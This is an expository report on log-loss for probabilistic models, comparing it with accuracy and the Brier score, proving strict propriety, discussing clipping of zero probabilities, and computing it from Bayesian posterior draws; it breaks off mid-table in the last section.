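# Comparing probabilistic models by log-loss on fitted and held-out data

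## Predicted probabilities, log-loss and the two kinds of data

Log-loss measures how good a set of predicted probabilities turned out to be. Weather services, hospitals and machine-learning engineers can use it to choose between models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. The log-loss of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it is low when that probability was high.

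In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace log-loss back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Forecasters call it the logarithmic score, machine-learning people call it cross-entropy or logistic loss, and Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*, called it ignorance. These quantities differ at most in sign and unit.

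Suppose a model gives the probability of rain each morning. Here is an invented week of its forecasts.

| Day | Probability of rain | What happened | Probability given to what happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.80 | rain | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Tuesday | 0.30 | dry | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Wednesday | 0.40 | rain | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Thursday | 0.10 | dry | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Friday | 0.70 | rain | 0.70 | 0.357 |

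The fourth column is the probability the model gave to what happened. On a rainy day this is the forecast, and on a dry day it is one minus the forecast, because a model that gives 30% to rain gives 70% to no rain. The last column is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the fourth. Tuesday and Friday have the same loss because the model gave 70% to what happened on both days.

As a formula, let p be the forecast probability of the event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

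loss = −[ y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

One of the two terms is always zero, so the formula just selects the right entry for the fourth column. The log-loss of a set of forecasts is the mean of the individual losses. The five losses above add up to 1.958, so their mean is 0.392. Wednesday's loss makes up nearly half of the total.

### Reading the scale

A log-loss of 0 means that the model gave probability 1 to every outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day scores 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) whatever the weather, so 0.693 is a useful baseline for yes/no questions. The rain model's log-loss of 0.392 is well below it.

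Log-loss has no upper limit. The loss is 4.605 when a model gives 1% to something that then happens, 6.908 when it gives 0.1%, and infinite when it gives zero. Large losses like these can dominate the average over a small sample. If it had rained on Thursday, when the forecast was 10%, the model's log-loss for the week would have been 0.831, which is worse than that of a forecaster who says 50% every day.

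Software usually replaces an infinite log-loss with a finite one. scikit-learn's *log_loss*, the standard Python function for computing log-loss, moves any probability of exactly 0 or 1 inwards by machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store. This caps a single loss at about 36 in double precision and about 16 in single precision. A finite average may therefore include a forecast whose true loss is infinite, and the same predictions can get a different average when stored at lower precision.

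### Units and sign

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm, as Shannon explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Base 2 gives bits, and base e, the natural logarithm, gives what Shannon called natural units, now called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the rain model's log-loss of 0.392 nats is 0.565 bits. The forecaster who always predicts 50% has a log-loss of about 0.693 nats, which is exactly one bit.

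Roulston and Smith based their measure on data compression. A code designed around the forecasts to record the outcomes as briefly as possible uses, on average, about as many binary digits per outcome as the log-loss in bits, so better forecasts allow a shorter record.

The sign of the score is a convention, and the literature uses both. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximise, so they drop the minus sign. Most of the more recent work treats it as a loss to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and this report does the same, so lower is better. Log-losses are in nats and are means per observation unless the text names a total. scikit-learn also returns the mean by default, but it can return the sum on request.

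### More than two outcomes

When there are several possible outcomes, the log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. A forecast of 60% dry, 30% drizzle and 10% downpour has a loss of 1.204 if it drizzles, and the loss would be the same however the remaining 70% were split between the other two classes. The order of the classes doesn't matter either. If there is a downpour, a model that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.303, whether it put the other 90% on drizzle, the nearest class, or on dry weather. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of scoringrules, a Python package for scoring forecasts, describes other scores that take nearness into account.

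For a continuous quantity such as temperature, log-loss uses the probability density the model gave to the observed value instead of a probability. A density can be greater than 1, so the loss can be negative, and its size depends on the unit of measurement, so losses of 0 and 0.693 no longer have a special meaning.

### The loss that no forecaster can avoid

Even a perfect forecaster has some log-loss on events that can't be predicted with certainty. Suppose it rains on 70% of days of a certain type, and nothing observable in the morning distinguishes the wet days from the dry ones. A forecaster who knows this gives rain a probability of 0.70 every time. The loss is 0.357 on the 70% of days when it rains and 1.204 on the other 30%, so the long-run average is 0.611. This average is the entropy of the event, which is the expected log-loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

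If an overconfident forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.90 on the same days, the long-run loss rises to 0.765. The increase of 0.154 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast ones, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. For true probabilities q and forecasts p, it is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all outcomes. This forecaster does worse than one who always says 50%, whose loss is 0.693.

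The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution (Lindgren 2026, *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Edinburgh lecture notes). This is why statisticians call log-loss strictly proper, a term the next section discusses. With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities or can calculate the two parts directly from them. A loss of 0.65 might come from a very good model of a nearly unpredictable event or a poor model of an easily predicted one.

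### Fitted data and held-out data

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to suit a set of observations. Fitting procedures often do this by reducing log-loss, which is how people usually fit logistic regression (a standard model for yes/no outcomes) and many neural networks. In-sample loss is log-loss on the observations used to fit the model, and held-out loss is log-loss on observations not used to fit it. The two sets of observations are also called training data and test data. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) uses the terms "training set" and "holdout set".

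For example, the ADNEX model gives the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, whose data had not been used to fit it.

Fitted and held-out data are kept apart because a fitted model adapts to accidents in the data it was fitted to. Lindgren demonstrates this with a simulation. He generated 20 data points from a model with four parameters, fitted a model of the same form to them, and compared the fitted model with the true one. On those 20 points the fitted model has a log-loss of 1.390 and the true model 1.420. (These figures are converted from the score he tabulates, which for bell-shaped forecasts is twice the log-loss minus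 a constant.) The fitted model can only have beaten the true one by learning some of the noise. On 2,000 fresh points the order reverses, with 1.674 for the fitted model and 1.460 for the true one. The reversal is somewhat exaggerated because the fresh points cover twice the range of the original ones, so the fitted model has to extrapolate. The direction is general, though. In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) state the rule that the score on the observed data, where higher is better, overestimates the score to expect on future data.

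### Posterior draws

An ordinary fit gives one value for each parameter, while a Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution over the possible values, called the posterior. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and then shifts weight towards the values that explain the data well.

The documentation for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling, includes a worked example about wells in Bangladesh. Surveyors asked 3,020 people whose wells had elevated arsenic whether they were interested in getting water from a neighbour's well. The model predicts each answer from the arsenic level and the distance to the nearest safe well. The posterior for the arsenic coefficient centres on 0.46, with 95% of its weight between 0.38 and 0.54.

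For most models the posterior has no usable formula, so the software samples from it instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC moves from one set of parameter values to another so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each saved set of values is a posterior draw. In the wells example, one draw consists of an intercept, a distance coefficient and an arsenic coefficient.

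Every draw is a complete model in its own right and gives its own probability to each observation. That makes a matrix, with one row per draw and one column per observation. For the week of rain forecasts, with only three draws, it might look like this, where each cell holds the probability that the draw gave to what happened that day:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
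| Draw 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Draw 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The fourth column of the first table gives the average of each column of the matrix. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter of Stan's user guide, calls the resulting distribution the posterior predictive distribution. Whether one averages before or after taking logarithms matters a great deal, as a section below explains. The matrix for the wells has 4,000 rows and 3,020 columns, and in practice its cells hold the logarithms of the probabilities.

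The draws come from the fitted data alone. Predicting new cases takes only the saved draws and the new cases' predictors, so one fit yields two matrices with the same 4,000 rows, one per draw. One matrix has a column for each fitted case and is used for in-sample loss; the other has a column for each new case and is used for held-out loss.

Bayesian software tends to report a total instead of a mean, with the opposite sign from log-loss. It estimates the expected log predictive density (elpd), which is the total log score expected on a new data set of the same size. For the wells model the estimate is −1968.5, which the software gets by approximating how well it would predict each person's answer from a model fitted to everyone else. Changing the sign and dividing by the 3,020 people gives a log-loss of 0.652. This is not far below 0.693, the log-loss from giving everyone a probability of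 0.5. Arsenic and distance help predict who would switch wells, but predictions for any one person remain quite uncertain.

### Calibration and discrimination

A log-loss is a single number, and two rather different virtues go into it.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In Lindgren's example, which is again about rain, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other forecast value. Checking this requires the outcomes as well as the forecasts, and five days are far too few.

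Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not. A common measure is the c statistic, also known as AUROC. It considers every pair made of one case with the event and one without, and is the share of these pairs in which the case with the event got the higher probability. A model that ranks cases no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The rain model's forecasts covered three wet days and two dry ones, which makes six pairs, and it ranked all six correctly, so it scores 1.

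Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a model can have one without the other. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but does not discriminate at all between wet and dry days. ADNEX discriminated well among the 894 women, with a c statistic of 0.91, but it was mildly miscalibrated. Its probabilities added up to only about 350 malignant tumours, while 434 of the women had one.

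Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The ranking of the patients stays the same, so the c statistic stays at 0.91, but even a woman at very high risk would now be advised against the more extensive operation. Dividing the week of rain forecasts by 100 likewise leaves the c statistic at 1 but raises the log-loss from 0.392 to 3.063.

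## Why log-loss is used instead of accuracy

Accuracy is the simplest way to judge predicted probabilities. It counts every forecast above 50% as a yes and every forecast below it as a no, then measures the share that were correct. Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, but it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, while log-loss scores them very differently. This difference matters for choosing between models because log-loss, unlike accuracy, is a strictly proper scoring rule.

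### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. She can calculate the expected loss of any forecast by weighting its loss on a wet day by 70% and its loss on a dry day by 30%. A scoring rule is proper if announcing her true belief minimizes her expected loss, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss.

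Some scoring rules look sensible but reward exaggeration. One such rule sets the loss to one minus the probability given to what happened. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives her an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives her an expected loss of only 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery treat the same rule as a reward, called the linear score, and point out that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

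The same arithmetic applies to models. If it rains on 70% of days of some type, the linear score ranks a model that always gives 100% above one that gives the correct 70%, and more data makes this wrong ranking more certain. Under a strictly proper score, the model with the true probabilities has the lowest loss in the long run.

### Proof that log-loss is strictly proper

Let q be the true probability of an event and p the forecast. The expected log-loss is

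L(p) = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to the forecast is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

For forecasts between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the derivative has the sign of p − q. The expected loss therefore falls until p reaches q and rises after that, so its only minimum is at p = q. If q is exactly 0 or 1, one term of L(p) vanishes and the loss reaches zero only at p = q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) also proves the result by differentiating.

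Subtracting the expected loss of the honest forecast gives the price of a wrong one:

L(p) − L(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A model's expected log-loss exceeds the entropy L(q) by the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which was 0.154 for the overconfident rain forecaster in the previous section. The entropy is the same for every model of the same events, so the difference between two models' expected log-losses equals the difference between their divergences.

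The divergence can also be interpreted in terms of betting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a bettor who splits all her wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to the forecast, with a bookmaker who doubles her stake on the outcome that occurs. On average, each bet adds ln 2 minus the log-loss to the logarithm of her wealth. Using the wrong probabilities instead of the true ones lowers this average by exactly the divergence.

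### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose again that it rains on 70% of days of a certain type. Any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of rain and is right 70% of the time, while any forecast below 50% is right 30% of the time. The honest forecast of 70% achieves the highest possible accuracy, so accuracy (which statisticians also call the zero-one score) is proper. But forecasts of 51% and 99% achieve the same accuracy, so it is not strictly proper.

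In one of the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two sources report probabilities for the same question from independent evidence, and a rule combines them. Averaging reports of 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.55. Multiplying their odds, which is correct in this set-up, gives 0.63. The two methods always fall on the same side of 50%, so their accuracy is identical however long the simulation runs. Yet the log-loss from averaging is 0.089 bits (0.062 nats) per question higher than that of the correct probabilities. A bettor who averages therefore has about half the wealth of one who uses the correct probabilities after ten bets, and 1/478 of it after a hundred.

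*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a language model to forecast news events, with and without a step that rescales its rewards. The rescaling left the accuracy of the model's top choices largely unchanged but made its probabilities worse under a strictly proper score.

Accuracy is least informative about rare events. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a model that raises a patient's probability of having a disease from one in a million to one in a thousand. The best yes/no prediction is "no disease" in both cases, so accuracy stays the same. If one in a thousand is the true rate, the change lowers the expected log-loss from 0.0138 to 0.0079.

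Bob Carpenter saw yes/no thinking cause confusion when he advised a researcher who was predicting failures of industrial components. The model's highest probability for any component was about 20%, and the researcher worried that it predicted no failures at all. But among 20 components that each have a 20% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is four. The model may have been good, even though its accuracy would have been the same as that of a rule that always predicts "no failure".

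### Three forecasters with the same accuracy

Nine out of ten trains arrived on time. Forecaster A had given every train a 90% chance of being on time, B had given 60% and C had given 99.9%. All three were right about nine of the ten trains.

The table also shows the Brier score, which is the other common strictly proper score for yes/no events. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. (Some papers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the number, as *RCProb* (2026), a paper on classification rules, warns.)

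| Forecaster | Forecast for each train | Accuracy | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.6 | 90% | 0.551 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.999 | 90% | 0.692 | 0.100 |

A scores best on both log-loss and the Brier score because both are strictly proper and A's prediction of 90% matches the actual frequency. B beats C on log-loss, but C comfortably beats B on the Brier score.

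Nearly all of C's log-loss comes from the one late train. C gave lateness a probability of 0.001, so that train has a loss of 6.908, and the other nine have about 0.001 each. C's average loss is almost exactly the 0.693 that a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. In the betting game, £100 would grow to £3,967 on A's forecasts and £413 on B's, but to only £101 on C's. The squared error for a single train cannot exceed 1, so C's late train adds at most 0.1 to the average Brier score.

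### Why log-loss and the Brier score disagree

Whether B or C is more useful depends on who uses the forecasts. Suppose each traveller must choose between the train and a taxi. Taking the taxi when the train would have been on time wastes one taxi fare. Taking a train that runs late costs the equivalent of K taxi fares, where K depends on what the traveller misses. The train is the better choice when its probability of being on time is above K/(K + 1), so each traveller has a threshold that depends on K. The table shows what three travellers would lose over the ten trains, in taxi fares, compared with perfect foresight.

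| Traveller | Cost of a late train | Threshold | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a friend | 1 fare | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Going to an interview | 4 fares | 80% | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Catching a flight | 99 fares | 99% | 9 | 9 | 99 |

Accuracy measures only how well the forecasts serve the first traveller. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes it as one of a family of scores that each test a single threshold, which for accuracy is one half. B's forecasts are not confident enough for the interview and lead to nine unnecessary taxis, while C's lead to disastrous decisions for the flight. A's forecasts are never worse than B's or C's.

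Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes/no events are, under mild conditions, weighted sums over all these thresholds. Scale the stakes at each threshold t so that the cost of a false alarm (acting on an event that does not happen) is t and the cost of a miss is 1 − t. Then

loss(p, y) = ∫ w(t) cost(t, p, y) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

At threshold t, the penalty is 1 − t if the event happens and the forecast was below t, t if it does not happen and the forecast was above t, and zero otherwise. A score integrates this penalty over all thresholds, and scores differ in the weight w(t) they give each one. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives w(t) as 2 at every threshold for the Brier score and 1/[t(1 − t)] for log-loss. For an event that happens after a forecast of p, integrating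 2(1 − t) from p to 1 gives the Brier score, (1 − p)², and integrating 1/t over the same range gives the log-loss, −ln(p).

The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 11 at 90%, 101 at 99% and 1,001 at 99.9%. A wrong forecast does harm only at thresholds that lie between it and the true probability, because only there does it change anyone's decision. B's forecasts therefore cost something at thresholds from 60% to 90%, and C's at thresholds from 90% to 99.9%. Splitting the excess loss over A by threshold gives:

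| Forecaster and thresholds | Excess Brier score | Excess log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| B, 60% to 90% | 0.0900 | 0.226 |
| C, 90% to 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| C, 99% to 99.9% | 0.0017 | 0.222 |

C's error affects a narrow range of decision thresholds, so it barely changes its Brier score. But about 60% of C's excess log-loss comes from people who would act only if they were at least 99% sure.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they count every threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) notes that under the Brier score, a threshold of 90% matters as much as one of 5%, even for a decision maker who uses only one of them. Which score has equal weights also depends on how the costs are scaled. In the formula above, the two costs at each threshold add up to 1. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) instead let the costs grow towards the extremes, so that at a threshold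 of 99% a false alarm has a cost of 100 and a miss a cost of about 1. On that scale, equal weights produce log-loss, and the Brier score gives more weight to the middle thresholds. Log-loss therefore suits users whose near-certain decisions also have the highest stakes.

Other scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares log-loss and the Brier score with three other strictly proper scores as training signals for language models. Two of these come from the beta family, whose weights follow the shape of a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, peaking at 12.5%, while Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%.

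### Where these ideas came from

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts with the first attempt to design a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the requirement that honest forecasts score best in expectation, and described all the scores that meet it for a finite set of outcomes. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently named such scores "proper" in 1968.

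Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made the theory of proper scores part of the foundations of subjective probability. The result named after him and McCarthy can be shown on a graph of expected loss against the true probability q. The expected loss of an honest forecaster, who announces q, follows a curve, which is the entropy for log-loss and q(1 − q) for the Brier score. If a forecaster instead announces the same p whatever the value of q, her expected loss is a straight line that touches the curve at q = p. A score is proper when the curve is concave, because the line then never passes below it, and strictly proper when the curve also has no straight stretches.

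For accuracy, measured as the share of wrong predictions, the curve is a tent with its peak at 50%. The lines for forecasts of 51% and 99% both lie along the same side of the tent, so accuracy scores the two forecasts the same. Schervish's weight on a threshold is how sharply the curve bends there. The tent bends only at 50%, so accuracy puts all its weight on that threshold.

Gneiting and Raftery combined these lines of research in a 2005 report, published as a journal article in 2007. They extended the theorem to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity, including continuous ones, and most later work on the subject builds on their paper.

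### The only local score

Log-loss ignores how a model divided its probability among the outcomes that did not happen, as the downpour example in the previous section showed. Statisticians call such a score local. The Brier score is not local when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a model gave a downpour 10% and the downpour happened. The Brier score, summed over all classes, is 1.62 if the model put the other 90% on drizzle, but 1.215 if it split the 90% evenly between drizzle and dry weather.

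José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score for a continuous quantity has the form a ln(p) + f(x), where p is the density at the observed value x, a is a nonnegative constant, and f does not depend on the forecast. The logarithmic score is therefore the only such score, apart from the scale and the added term. In the 1960s, Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill had proved a similar result for a finite set of outcomes.

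With three or more outcomes, a smooth proper score that depends only on the forecast probability of the outcome that occurs must be a logarithm, up to scaling and an added constant. Suppose the outcomes have true probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and the reward for outcome i is s(pᵢ), where pᵢ is its forecast probability. The forecaster maximises the sum of qᵢ s(pᵢ), subject to the forecasts adding up to 1. At the maximum, qᵢ s′(pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome, or she could gain by moving some probability from one outcome to another. If the score is proper, forecasting the true probabilities achieves the maximum, so q₁ s′(q₁) = q₂ s′(q₂). If q₂ varies while q₁ stays fixed and q₃ takes up the difference, the left side does not change. So x s′(x) must be constant, which gives s(x) = a ln(x) + b.

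The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which makes every score local. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) accordingly limits the uniqueness claim to questions with more than two options. Locality is therefore no reason to choose log-loss over the Brier score for yes/no forecasts.

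*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) showed that the theorem's version for a finite set of outcomes holds even without assuming that the scoring function is smooth. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) relaxed the meaning of "local" so that the score may also use the slope and curvature of the density at the observed value, which allows other proper scores. One of them, the Hyvärinen score, is the basis of a method for fitting models in machine learning.

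Bernardo assumed that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. Meteorologists have disputed this. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast that put most of its probability on 19 seems better than one that put it on 5, even if both gave the same density to 20. Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's assumption debatable and recommend the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which gives credit for near misses. It applies the Brier score to the question "will the value be at most x?" for every x and adds up the results. For the downpour, the same sum over the two boundaries between the three classes is 0.81 if the other 90% was on drizzle and 1.62 if it was on dry weather.

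Choosing log-loss or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can change how real forecasters rank. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, used both to rank the leading teams in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts. An ensemble came first on both, but the team that was sixth on log-loss was second on CRPS, and the team that was fourth on log-loss was eighth on CRPS. In general, log-loss favoured forecasters with wide distributions and CRPS favoured those with narrow ones. For example, if a quantity is normally distributed, a forecast with twice the true variance has a lower expected log-loss than one with half of it, and the reverse is true for CRPS.

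Strict propriety does not prevent such disagreements, because it guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first, and real models seldom equal the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

### Infinite losses and clipping

The main objection to log-loss is that a model's average loss becomes infinite if it assigns 0% to even one event that then happens. A model can produce an exact zero for trivial reasons. It may estimate the probability as the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, when there were none, or the software may round a very small number to zero.

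Log-loss gives an infinite penalty when an event happens that the model forecast at 0%. This is defensible because a 0% forecast means that the event is impossible. If the outcomes are independent, the total log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. That probability is zero if the model ruled out any one of them, so the total is infinite. Later forecasts cannot make up for this, just as a bettor who has lost all her money on one outcome has nothing left to bet with.

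The Brier score is finite here, but for an event with a true probability p\* below one half, it ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast higher than 2p\*, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* shows. If the chance of an earthquake in some area is 1 in 1,000, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 3 in 1,000. The excess log-loss is only 0.0009 for the 3 in 1,000 forecast and infinite for the forecast of zero. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from examples like this that the Brier score should not be trusted to choose between forecasts. That warning is fair for rare events but too strong for others.

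Log-loss is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to an event that happens. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces very small probabilities with a floor, as scikit-learn does with machine epsilon. Floors vary enormously, and so does the effect of one such forecast on the log-loss.

| Source | Floor | Largest possible single loss | Effect on the mean over 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
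| *RCProb* | 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | +0.035 |
| Tammet and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | +0.014 |
| Ye and colleagues | 10⁻³ | 6.9 | +0.007 |

Changing the floor could therefore reverse the ranking of two models whose log-losses differ by 0.02. Neither the data nor the theory determines the floor, so a published log-loss should include the floor and the number of forecasts it altered.

Clipping can also break propriety, as Ye and colleagues prove for a floor applied only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and the true probability of an event is 0.0005. If the event happens, the loss is 6.908 whether the forecast was 0.0005 or zero, because both are below the floor. If it does not happen, a forecast of zero has no loss, while a forecast of 0.0005 has a loss of 0.0005. Forecasting zero therefore has a lower expected loss than forecasting the true probability, 0.0035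 against 0.0040.

For yes/no events, a safer version clips the forecast itself at both ends, so that it lies between the floor and one minus the floor. With a floor of 0.001, forecasts of 0.0005 and zero both become 0.001 and have the same loss whatever happens. An honest forecast still has the lowest expected loss, so the score is proper, but it is not strictly proper for events rarer than the floor, because other forecasts tie with the honest one. The difference between the two versions is negligible with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. With a floor of 0.001 and many rare events, the less safe version can reward a model for declaring them impossible.

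Recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after the fact, does not always help. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) uses a common form that stretches and shifts the log-odds. No such adjustment changes a forecast of exactly 0 or 1.

Another option is a bounded, strictly proper score. The Brier score is one, so it needs no floor on the probabilities, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main training runs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the confidence of AI agents on long tasks, where they often report 95% or 100% even when they go on to fail. It keeps log-loss as the default and adds the Brier score and Beta(2,4), a bounded, asymmetric member of the beta family. Beta(2,4) gives a forecast of 0% for something that happens twice the penalty of a forecast of 100% for something that doesn't.

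### When another score is the better choice

If the forecasts will be used for one known decision, the cost of the resulting choices is a better measure than any general-purpose score. Tammet and colleagues consider a system that either sends an AI's answer to a human reviewer or releases it. If a review costs 20% as much as releasing a faulty answer, the right rule is to review whenever the probability of a fault is above 20%, and each model can be scored by the money it wastes. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing the average cost by the average cost of the best fixed decision, which is the best choice to make every time without a forecast. A value above 1 then means that using the model costs more than ignoring it. For the traveller with a flight to catch, the best fixed decision is to take a taxi, and by this measure A scores 1 and C scores 11.

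Accuracy is such a cost measure, and it assigns the same cost to both kinds of error. Carpenter wrote that in ten years of industrial machine learning he never met a customer whose costs were equal. When the costs are equal, accuracy is a good score for the decision, but it is of little help to anyone who later uses the same model with different costs.

One reader of Gelman's post took the argument further. If a model will be used for only one decision, rare cases that do not affect that decision could make its log-loss infinite. The user would be right to ignore this, since improving the probabilities of those cases would waste time. The case for log-loss gets stronger as a model's future uses become more varied, and it is strongest for scientific results that anyone might use for any purpose.

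The Brier score is a reasonable choice when forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are unavoidable, or when nobody will act on very small differences near the extremes. Log-loss is the better choice when it matters whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on the mathematics of forecasting, recommends it because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before they announce very low probabilities. Log-loss also penalises underconfidence less than overconfidence. If the true probability is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier score, but the excess log-loss is 0.011 for the first and 0.021 for the second. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, in general, when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, the less confident one has the lower expected log-loss.

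Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Theory offers limited guidance on which to choose, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on choosing between proper scores very sparse compared with the work on characterising them. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work. If they rank two models differently, the cause is often a few extreme forecasts, which the analyst can then examine individually.

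Both scores combine calibration and discrimination in one number; a later section separates the two. Both scores also depend on how predictable the events were, so people use skill scores as well. Log-loss is rather flat away from the extremes, as Carpenter later remarked. When the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 15% raises the expected log-loss by only 0.011 per case, although a 50% overestimate of a risk could matter a great deal to an insurer.

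## Computing log-loss from posterior draws

Log-loss is calculated from one probability per observation, but a Bayesian fit with 4,000 posterior draws gives 4,000 for each. The analyst must average the probabilities, the losses or the parameters. These choices give different log-losses for the same model and data, and the three are easy to confuse.

### Three calculations on one matrix

The matrix from the first section has S draws as rows and N observations as columns, and pₛᵢ is the probability that draw s gave to the outcome of observation i.

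The predictive loss averages the probabilities in each column and then takes the logarithm:

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln[ (1/S) Σₛ pₛᵢ ]

The average in the brackets is the posterior predictive probability. Without the minus sign and the division by N, the formula gives what *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* calls the log pointwise predictive density (lppd). "Pointwise" means one observation at a time.

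The average loss over draws, also known as the Gibbs loss, takes the logarithm of every cell first:

−(1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σₛ ln pₛᵢ

Computing the log-loss of each row and then averaging the rows gives the same number.

The plug-in loss replaces the draws with a single set of parameter values θ̂, usually the posterior means:

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | θ̂)

In general this needs the parameters as well as the matrix. Logistic regression is an exception because its log-odds (logit), ln[p/(1 − p)], are a weighted sum of the coefficients. Converting a column to log-odds, averaging, and converting back therefore gives the same probability as using the posterior mean coefficients.

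Suppose three posterior draws gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to an event that happened. The mean probability is 0.667, so the predictive loss is 0.405. The losses for the individual draws are 0.105, 0.223 and 1.204, which average 0.511. On the logit scale the draws are 2.197, 1.386 and −0.847, with a mean of 0.912. That mean converts back to a probability of 0.713, which gives a plug-in loss of 0.338.

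The table also shows the losses if the event had not happened, and the log-loss for the week of rain forecasts, computed by treating that matrix as the output of a logistic regression.

| Calculation | Event happens | Event does not happen | Week of rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.392 |
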